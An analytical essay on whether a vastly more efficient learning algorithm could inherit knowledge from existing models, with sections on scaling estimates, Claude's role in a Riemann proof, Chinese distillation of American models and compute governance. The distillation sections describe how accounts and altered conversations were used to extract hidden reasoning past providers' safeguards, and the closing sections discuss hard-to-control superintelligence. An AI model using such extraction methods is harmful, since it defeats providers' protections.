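Byrnes disputes this kind of evidence. He says that if a program practises millions of games in its own model, those games are part of how it learns, even if it played only a hundred real ones. People who are replaying or imagining something mostly aren't attending to their senses, so imagined experience mostly replaces real experience rather than adding to it. He also points out that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours.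 In reply, the essay's author gave about a 60% chance that a much larger EfficientZero V2, with a few known additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

The role of the senses is also disputed. By the essay's estimate, a twelve-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading model's training text contains. But Byrnes notes that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else. This is good evidence that the amount of sensory data doesn't explain much of the gap.

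Brain size explains some of it, and a formula shows how much. DeepMind's Chinchilla study, which examined how to divide compute between a model's size and its data, described a model's loss with a simpler form of the formula that Busbridge and colleagues used for ordinary training:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. When a developer divides a compute budget in the best way, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. An infinitely large model would have no A/N^α term, so the data term could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without changing the loss. The model would therefore need less data by a factor of

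(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the study's values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. Dwarkesh Patel makes the same point in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), using a factor of ten. A brain has perhaps 15 times as many synapses as the largest current models are rumoured to have weights. By the same formula, this would reduce the data needed only about fourfold. Patel estimates that people hear and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Size alone therefore explains very little of the difference.

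Patel's essay also contains a serious objection to relying on inherited knowledge. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but a pretrained model still needs huge amounts of expert data for each new skill. In reinforcement learning, it may make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a single task. If missing knowledge were the main reason models learn slowly, pretrained models should already learn quickly, because they have that knowledge.

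*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* points out that a language model can often pick up a new notation from one example in its prompt, but learns slowly when the lesson has to go into its weights. This fits Tyre's picture rather well, since it suggests that models already have the knowledge but lack a good way to add to it permanently. A learning rule that did this could bring a large gain soon after someone combined it with an existing model.

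It is still unclear how much compute a brain-like algorithm would need. Byrnes says he bases his low figure mainly on an estimate of what the brain computes, not on how few examples people need. A gaming chip performs very roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so it would need about three hundred years to perform the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra estimates for a lifetime. A thousand such chips would need about four months. Byrnes's forecast is therefore plausible only if Cotra's figure is far too high. It may be, because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity does useful computation.

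No known brain-inspired learning rule beats gradient descent on the tasks that matter to AI companies. That is some evidence against Byrnes's view, but it covers only the rules people have thought of so far.

### How quickly a new method matures

Even an efficient algorithm would arrive gradually if its first version were thousands of times less efficient than its final one. Language models offer a precedent, though people disagree about what it shows. One widely cited estimate is that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main innovations in small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimate that other innovations from the period multiply that gain by less than ten.

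Byrnes discusses their work in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) and attributes much of the missing gain to the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. If that advantage is ten times larger in a 2025 model than in a 2018 one, the usual method of measurement shows a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even if nobody changed the algorithm in between. He thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, amount to about a factor of ten. He concludes that researchers quickly get close to the limit of a new method, which supports his expectation of a sudden breakthrough, though he says such analogies are not very strong evidence.

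The transformer's history suggests that the breakthrough could be sudden in a different way, if the new algorithm's advantage grows with compute. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements helped more at larger amounts of compute. A new algorithm of this kind could look unremarkable on one chip and show its full advantage only on a cluster. Someone with little compute might discard it, while a company that tried it at scale would see a jump in performance.

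A new method wouldn't have to wait for large clusters to be built, because they already exist, as Scott Alexander emphasises in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, which they have now done. Alexander also gives a simple estimate of when a new paradigm might arrive. If we know only that the last one came *a* years ago, the chance of still waiting after another *t* years is roughly *a*/(*a* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so by this estimate there is a 25% chance of something equally important within three years and a 50% chance within nine.

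Alexander nevertheless expects no great jump. He argues that companies have little reason to risk a new paradigm while language models still improve with scale. If that improvement stopped, they would try existing proposals, and progress would continue from the same place at about the same rate. This seems right if the new method only replaces a stalled one. But a company with a large cluster would probably progress faster than before if the new method learned a thousand times as efficiently.

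### How much inheritance could add

None of these writers estimates how much an inherited start would contribute. A simple calculation illustrates the possible effect, though it is not a forecast. Suppose a fraction f of the compute used to train the new system goes into acquiring knowledge that it could instead inherit using no compute. Inheritance then reduces the compute needed to 1 − f of the original amount, so the same compute goes 1/(1 − f) times as far.

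Greenblatt measures the size of a large jump using effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. He treats two years of progress as a factor of about 400, or 20 per year. At that rate, multiplying effective compute by x equals 12 × ln x / ln 20 months of progress.

| Inheritable fraction f | Gain, 1/(1 − f) | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 months |
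| 0.9 | 10 | 9 months |
| 0.99 | 100 | 18 months |
| 0.995 | 200 | 21 months |
| 0.9975 | 400 | 24 months |

Inheritance alone falls far short of the jump that Greenblatt considers unlikely if f is 0.9, but comes close if f is 0.995. The result depends almost entirely on the share of the cost that remains, which is 10% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

The transfer also takes compute. If it takes a fraction r of the original compute, the gain is 1/(1 − f + r). The weight conversions described earlier took between about 0.4% and 3% of the original pretraining compute. With f at 0.995 and r at 0.03, the gain falls from 200 to 29, which is worth about 13 months. A student that can learn only from its teacher's outputs would save much less. In the distillation examples, the students saved between a quarter and half of the compute, so their gain is no higher than the one in the first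 row.

Greenblatt's rate is uncertain. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) reports that the training compute of leading models grew 4.5-fold a year, so better methods and data would have to supply the other factor of 4.4. If they supplied less, each gain in the table would equal more months of progress. Greenblatt also warns that effective compute may not mean much for a jump this large, because current methods may have limits that no amount of compute can overcome.

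### Matching a teacher and surpassing it

The table measures how much less training is needed to reach a given level of capability, not whether a new level is reached. Priming's gain on this measure was roughly 240, but the converted model was no more capable than the original after the same further training, so it didn't advance the frontier of AI capability.

The compute needed to match an existing AI capability falls quickly. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates the drop at 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages the data. Its estimate for the coming year is about 20-fold, with a range from 2-fold to 200-fold. The higher estimates depend heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, that probably used far more compute than they needed, which made them easy to match with less.

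Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source language model, cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. It is not a breakthrough in capability, since it only matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold saving in cost might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data.

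To surpass its teacher, a student has to learn things the teacher doesn't know, and it can't inherit those. Suppose that with the new algorithm, training to the teacher's level takes 1 unit of compute and training to a much higher level takes 10. A student that inherits everything the teacher knows still needs 9 units. The inheritable fraction is 0.1, and the gain is a factor of 1.1, which is worth about two weeks of progress. This is close to Pope's argument that reusing earlier models saves little when each new one takes several times as much compute.

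The fraction could be much larger if going beyond the teacher required little extra learning. Tyre's missing ingredient might be like that. A model that already knows every published result in biology and then gains a good way to learn from experiments might do new biology almost at once. In that case, inheritance would make the breakthrough much more sudden than a start from scratch would, because the new system would inherit the knowledge that takes most of the learning and need only a little more to reach capabilities that no earlier model had.

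### The Riemann hypothesis and AI-led research

A common objection to Byrnes's forecast is that someone would already have found a much better learning algorithm if one existed. Byrnes replied by comparing the algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Nobody had found a proof, even though one had long been worth a million dollars and fame. He argued that this didn't show the proof was complicated, because many proofs are elegant in hindsight.

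A proof came seventeen months later, after a failed attempt that Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described in August. A member of staff had asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to try the problem. Claude didn't solve it, but improved a longstanding result about how many of the relevant numbers obey the hypothesis. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files of computer-checkable steps, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independent checking programs found no errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann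 Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

The proof supports Byrnes on one point. An idea that people had sought for more than 160 years arrived with almost no public warning, and a better learning algorithm could too. But the proof's form fits his view less well, because the first version was clumsy and ran to about 17 million lines. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, and a much shorter version followed within five days. Greenblatt also expects the first version of a new learning algorithm to be clumsy, but he would expect the improvement to take a year or more.

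The proof is also evidence against Byrnes's 2025 prediction that language models would remain helpful tools, like a programming library, and never work as autonomously as a human researcher. Alpöge guided the early approach, but says that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Byrnes underestimated language models, at least in mathematics, so it is now much more likely that they will find the new algorithm or do most of the work toward it.

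Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI. Learning algorithms are harder to test than proofs, because a computer can check each step of a proof, but no program can confirm from a small experiment that an algorithm will still work at a thousand times the scale. If small tests are reliable enough, anyone with access to a strong model could find the algorithm. If they aren't, the search will need many large training runs, and the company that finds the algorithm will probably have a great many chips.

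Thinking may be the smaller part of the cost of searching for a learning algorithm. For the August result, Claude coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and wrote 31 million tokens, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). Many organisations could afford that much output, but only Anthropic had the model. If that search goes the same way, the company with the strongest unreleased model will have the best chance of finding the algorithm first.

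Whether people or language models find the new paradigm affects the pace of events, though Byrnes also said he didn't much care which it was, because he worries about what happens afterwards. His upper estimate of 30 person-years is about 60,000 working hours. Sixty AIs doing research day and night at human speed would finish that work in six weeks, if it divided neatly and they never had to wait for an experiment. They could also work out how to carry over the knowledge in existing models, which might be a hard research problem in itself.

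On the other hand, AI researchers that good would already have sped up the trend against which people judge a jump. Greenblatt's estimates allow for this. His probability of a jump worth two years of progress doubles from 10% to 20% when he includes the period after AI can fully automate AI research. By then, two years of progress at the old rate might take only months, and a saving from inherited knowledge that once equaled nine months of progress might equal only a few weeks.

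## Chinese developers and the distillation of American models

Chinese AI companies have fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, partly because the United States restricts exports. American companies and officials accuse the Chinese companies of making up some of the difference by training on the outputs of American models. This is the main real-world case so far of developers with less compute drawing on the models of developers with more. The Chinese models learn by gradient descent, like the American ones, so the case doesn't test a new learning algorithm. But it gives some idea of what outsiders can get from a model they can't download, how much it helps them, and whether the owner can stop them.

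### From R1 to Anthropic's figures

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons in writing before it answers and that came close to the best American models. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the reasoning of OpenAI's models by getting around a restriction that hid it from customers by default.

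Other Chinese researchers had written openly about using American outputs. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In November 2024, for instance, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual training examples for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The group also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. Papers like this are good evidence that the practice exists, because they come from the people who did it, but they don't support the accusations of fraud or show how widespread the practice was.

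Most accusations about the scale of distillation come from the American companies. In February 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models (The Deep View, *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

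Lambert estimated the amount of text for Moonshot and MiniMax by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The same assumption can also be used to estimate the amount for the other two companies.

| Company | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Estimated tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290–720 billion | Software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Programming, use of tools |
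| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Use of tools, programming, vision |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading of answers |

Anthropic says it identified the first three companies from internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched MiniMax's activity to that company's product plans. These accusations come from a competitor. SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that nobody has independently verified the counts.

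### The September advisory and China's reply

The US government took up the accusations in April 2026. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, to the heads of federal agencies. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3.

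On 8 September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on the distillation of American models. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of it. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development work, "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of acquiring the data.

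The advisory lists the models each company supposedly used but doesn't estimate how much they helped. Part of its timeline is also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek kept updating V3, so later versions could have used them, but the original R1 could not have.

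China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry also accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Chinese officials had been a little more accommodating in private. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

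The ministry is right that the technique is common. Anthropic says leading companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?* gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American lab that pretrained its Inkling model independently but used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin teaching it to follow instructions. The Institute for Law & AI points out that even Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

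The two cases differ in how the developers got access. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines could use it legally, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) therefore argues that Washington should punish fraud, not distillation itself. This distinction seems the most sensible one, and it makes the strength of the evidence for fraud more important than whether distillation took place.

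### What a paid service provides

A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own computers, so customers can only send text and get text back. This is enough for a synthetic curriculum, but not for weight transfer or for distillation in the original sense, which requires the teacher's full probabilities or internal signals. In the dispute between China and the United States, "distillation" mostly means training on text that another model generated.

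This restriction matters a lot. At each position in a text, a model like Qwen assigns probabilities to about 150,000 tokens, and the customer sees only the token it picked. The customer could ask the same question many times and count the answers, but that would be a slow way to recover the rest. In the earlier example of the BMW, the teacher gave "garbage truck" a probability of 0.04. Estimating this to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly

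(1 − 0.04) / (0.04 × 0.1²) = 2,400 answers

and this gives only one probability for one picture.

Besides answers, a service can provide grades and practice tasks. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria, making Claude a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. It also says distillers ask for large numbers of tasks for their own models to practise on. Grades and tasks might suit a new learning algorithm better than text to imitate, since any system that learns from rewards can use a grade. But in *How distillation is used today* (August 2026), Lambert doubts that Chinese companies gain much this way, because model-written grades are messy and the strongest models cost too much to use as graders throughout training.

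The most valuable text is the reasoning that comes before an answer. It shows the student how to reach the answer, which for a hard problem may be a single number. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning. Owners know this, and most now hide the reasoning or show only part of it.

The arrangement also splits the cost of distillation. The teacher's owner has already paid the largest cost, which is training the teacher, and the student's developer pays to train the student and to use the teacher as a service. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is that a team can save the answer to one expensive query and train on it repeatedly. Lambert calls distillation a "shortcut to more compute", because the teacher runs on someone else's chips.

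### How much of the quality distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the American outputs, which would settle the disagreement.

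The estimated quantities suggest that distillation matters mainly in the later stages of training. Even the highest estimate for Alibaba, 720 billion tokens, is only 2% of the 36 trillion tokens it used to pretrain Qwen3, far too little to supply most of a model's general knowledge. But it is a lot for post-training. Lambert notes that Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, used about 20 billion tokens for the stage in which a model imitates good answers. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to less than a fifth of that amount, and he expects they had a negligible effect.

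Imitation is also no longer the training stage that contributes most. Beren Millidge of the American AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that a teacher's text gives a model a good start, and reinforcement learning then produces the large gains. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's own attempts, which a teacher's outputs can't replace. The most successful method in the Atari experiments also used imitation first and reinforcement learning second.

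In its paper on R1, DeepSeek describes training a version of the model by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model and using no examples of reasoning. This worked, though Millidge describes the result as slightly odd and less efficient than starting from examples. The web now contains a lot of text written by models, so the pretrained model may already have been trained on some of their reasoning. Still, the experiment makes it hard to argue that Chinese developers had to copy a reasoning model to build one.

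The timing of China's progress is also hard to explain by distillation alone. SCSP plots the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index that combines more than 50 tests. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. The advisory dates the campaigns to "at least late 2024", so most of the narrowing happened before the period it describes, and the gap widened during a year of alleged large-scale distillation. This is weak evidence, since smaller-scale copying probably began earlier and American progress may have sped up in 2025 for other reasons. SCSP cautions that these data can't separate China's own advances from gains due to distillation.

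The advisory alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was still new in June 2026, and Kimi K3 was out by 21 July. Lambert therefore thinks Fable 5, the strongest American model, came too late to have had any real influence on Kimi K3, though it could help Moonshot's later models. Both could be partly right, because Moonshot could have collected the data and added some of it at the end of training without gaining much.

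There are also signs of independent progress. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, announced in August, has about 750 billion weights, a third as many as Kimi K3, but it outscored Kimi K3 on many tests and Fable 5 on some. Lambert, in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, calls this "really not a distillation story". But he has also warned that Chinese companies' approach to benchmarks makes them look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that many of the most important ideas, including reasoning models, came from American companies with a lot of compute.

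Distillation probably saves Chinese developers time and money, especially when they enter a field where American models are far ahead. Lambert gives the example of a difficult physics benchmark, where a developer could use a leading model's answers to get started. But distillation seems unlikely to explain most of the Chinese models' quality. Using the outputs well also takes research, since training on text from a stronger teacher sometimes makes a student worse.

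### The owners' defences

The oldest defence against distillation is a contract with the user. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid it without permission. Terms like these existed for years with little effect. Lambert says academics and small developers used to worry about the terms, but that no model owner took action against any of the smaller ones. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and a company that uses false accounts has already decided to ignore the terms.

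Hiding the reasoning is a stronger defence. Google at first showed customers Gemini's reasoning and then stopped, probably to prevent distillation. Anthropic encrypts the Claude reasoning it returns, so a customer's software can send it back in the next request but can't read it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes further restrictions introduced from August 2026. The service now checks that the customer hasn't altered the conversation that produced the reasoning, because distillers had used such changes to extract it. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked one, can use it again.

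Owners also look for bulk use. A single request for data analysis is harmless, but tens of thousands of similar requests from coordinated accounts suggest that someone is building a training set. Anthropic trains classifiers to detect such patterns and shares what it finds with other companies. When Fable's classifiers flag possible distillation, a weaker model answers instead and the user is told, according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*.

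The security agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive. This could make the answers much less useful for distillation, but a customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic faced a similar problem in June, when researchers objected to its planned hidden limits on using Fable 5 to develop other AI models. The company agreed to make the limits visible, as WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* reports.

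Finally, an owner can delay a model's release or keep it for internal use. This is the only complete defence against distillation through a service. It also delays followers, who start distilling a model as soon as it is available. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But a model earns no money from customers who can't use it, and Lambert doesn't expect any leading company to stop selling access to developers soon.

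It is hard to tell how well these defences work. Anthropic published its first figures in February, and the larger campaign it attributes to Alibaba began two months later, so the measures in place that spring evidently didn't deter everyone. Later measures may have done more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. An unnamed person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, but this is one person's account of one delay. New limits on Chinese access to chips abroad may now postpone the model further. Z.AI did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, and says that a new design lets it match models with three or four times as many weights.

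The law has added little so far. The main bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would create a public list of offenders and subject them to export controls and sanctions. A House committee approved it in April, but Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to affect very few additional people and companies (*H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). A second bill would have the government's standards agency advise companies on their defences (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). Despite Bessent's threat, the government had not put any Chinese company on its export blacklist over distillation by mid-October (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight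 Models*, 2026).

### Models that anyone can download

All of these defences depend on the model staying on its owner's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights, the full probabilities for every token and the activations in each layer, all of which a paid service withholds. The owner can't see what the user does with the model, limit requests or cut off access. Withdrawing the model later doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

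This makes all three routes available to the developer of a new learning algorithm. Priming, RADLADS, SpikingBrain and Dream each started from Qwen models that Alibaba had published, whose weights could not have been copied through a paid service. A developer with only the text from such a service would lose most of the compute savings of weight transfer.

An open model can be a useful teacher without being the best model available. At Greenblatt's rate of progress, a twentyfold gain in effective compute each year, the leading model has about 4.5 times the effective compute of a model six months behind it. An algorithm that learned a hundred times as efficiently as today's could easily make up that difference. The strongest model may not be the best teacher, either. Lambert reports that developers of open reasoning models have had trouble replacing their old teachers with stronger ones, and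 that a smaller, unexpected model often works best.

Open models can also pass on what their developers took from closed ones. If the accusations against Moonshot are correct, Inkling may have learned some skills from Kimi that Kimi had learned from American models, without Thinking Machines breaking any American company's terms. Once one developer gets past a closed model's defences and publishes the weights of its own model, others can learn from that model without getting past the defences themselves. Better safeguards on Claude or GPT would slow this process, but they can't affect models that people have already downloaded.

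Owners of closed models therefore can't stop a newcomer from starting with a great deal of existing knowledge. The newcomer's hardware is a more serious limit. At one byte per weight, a model the size of GLM-5.3 takes up 750 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory takes ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. A small team with a single gaming chip would have to start from a much smaller model with less knowledge, such as OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-20b, which the advisory lists among the models Moonshot distilled.

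## What large compute owners would keep, and which rules would apply

An efficient new algorithm would make a shortage of chips less of a problem for a small team, but the companies with the largest clusters could use it too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that everyone gets better performance from the same budget. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A hobbyist could then afford that accuracy, while a company that still spent $1,000 could do the equivalent of two hundred of the old training runs.

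### The same gain for unequal budgets

In their model, money buys operations, and operations produce performance:

performance = f(h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, h(i) is the number of operations it buys, and f is the performance the algorithm achieves with them. Cheaper chips improve h, and a better learning algorithm improves f.

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁷ FLOP to reach with today's methods. A large compute owner can use 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run, a mid-sized company 10²⁴ and a small team 10²², so none of them can reach it yet. An algorithm ten times as efficient would make the owner's run equivalent to 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, which is just enough. The company needs a thousandfold gain and the small team a hundred-thousandfold gain. By the time efficiency has improved enough for the team, the owner's run is equivalent to 10³¹ FLOP, still 10,000 times as much as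 the team's. Smaller developers therefore gain the capability eventually, but the owner reaches each new one before they do.

The owner's lead is worth less if performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute gains almost nothing there and latecomers can catch up. In direct competition, such as trading or lawsuits, even a small lead can be worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues also assume at first that budgets stay constant and that everyone gets the better algorithm at the same time. In practice, the largest investors have increased their budgets fastest and publish less and less about their methods, and both trends widen the gap.

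### Adding a teacher

The model also assumes that people can use only the capabilities of models they train themselves. A new algorithm that starts from a teacher breaks this assumption, because the small team benefits from compute that someone else paid for.

A simple extension shows the effect. Suppose that inherited knowledge just adds to what the new training provides:

effective compute = T + e · C

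T is the compute that went into the teacher, C is the compute for the new run, and e is the new algorithm's efficiency compared with today's methods. In this example, the small team has 10²² FLOP for its new run and uses an open-weight teacher that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The owner has 10²⁶ FLOP for its new run and uses a private teacher that took twice as much compute as the open-weight one.

| Efficiency gain e | Small team | Owner | Owner's lead | Lead without teachers |
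|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 5 times | 10,000 times |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 320 times | 10,000 times |
| 1,000 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁹ | 2,500 times | 10,000 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 1.0 × 10³² | 10,000 times | 10,000 times |

The teacher nearly closes the gap when the new algorithm is no better than the old one. As the algorithm improves, each side's own training matters more and the gap widens again. Greenblatt estimates that a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. At that rate, the lead in the first row is less than one standard deviation and the lead in the third is about four.

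The teacher still helps the small team reach a given level sooner. To reach 4 × 10²⁵, the team needs a thousandfold gain with the teacher and a four-thousandfold gain without it. The addition is crude, since nobody knows how well knowledge would carry over to a new learning rule. But it fits the result from the simulated humanoid described earlier, whose inherited advantage disappeared with enough training.

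### Tens of thousands of developers

Byrnes thinks efficiency will let tens of thousands of actors around the world train a superintelligence from scratch once the method is known and developed. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the compute that developers were using to train language models in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year, in what Pilz and colleagues call the first run to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth would be about 10²² FLOP. Thirty-two Nvidia H100 chips could do this in about a week. Byrnes also expects a two-week run on a single gaming chip, which would use only about a hundredth as much compute.

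This would be a serious problem for compute governance, the attempt to regulate AI through the chips it runs on. Byrnes says it would be only marginally helpful to know where every giant data centre is and what code it runs. He expects the breakthrough to come from researchers who test small models and publish the results freely. He thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate this work that the idea isn't worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against language models help these researchers, who can present their alternatives as safer.

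Pilz and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that the most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in models that large investors train, so governments can deal with the worst risks by watching the largest clusters, "at least for a time". They suggest that governments require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, and that cloud companies check their customers' identities and prepare to shut down harmful models quickly. The size of a cluster also limits how many copies of a model its owner can run, so watching clusters remains useful even once training needs little compute.

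Pilz and colleagues partly agree with Byrnes. They concede that oversight of compute may fail if a model lets individuals do great harm or if nobody can control the model, and Byrnes expects the new AI to be very hard to control. They differ mainly over the size of the efficiency gain. With a tenfold gain, the largest clusters would still produce the most dangerous systems for some time. With the gain Byrnes expects, the ten-thousandth superintelligence could arrive soon after the first, and the owners' lead would protect people only if a stronger AI can reliably stop a weaker one.

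Byrnes's system wouldn't need a teacher model. If the new algorithm did need one, the number of possible developers would depend on which models were good enough to teach it. If an open-weight model were good enough, his estimate of that number would barely change, because anyone with enough chips to train the system could also download the model. If only the strongest closed models were good enough, the possible developers would be the few companies that have them and anyone who stole the weights.

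### What the owners would still have

Owners have stronger models than outsiders can download, but the difference is fairly small. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed ones. Epoch AI, using its own capabilities index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. At Greenblatt's rate of progress, a three-month lead is equivalent to having 2.1 times as much effective compute, and a four-month lead to having 2.7 times as much.

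The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests probably measure a teacher's quality better. Raschka's figure also leaves out models that companies haven't released. But even a nine-month lag amounts to a factor of only about nine.

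The lag could also grow. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Those companies make the best open-weight models and had used foreign data centres to get around the limits on importing chips. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to those data centres entirely. A model that is three months behind at release will be nine months behind if nothing replaces it for six months. After a year without a replacement, it will be fifteen months behind, which corresponds to a factor of 42. The actual effect should be smaller because several other developers publish weights. Raschka put the best American open-weight model about six months behind.

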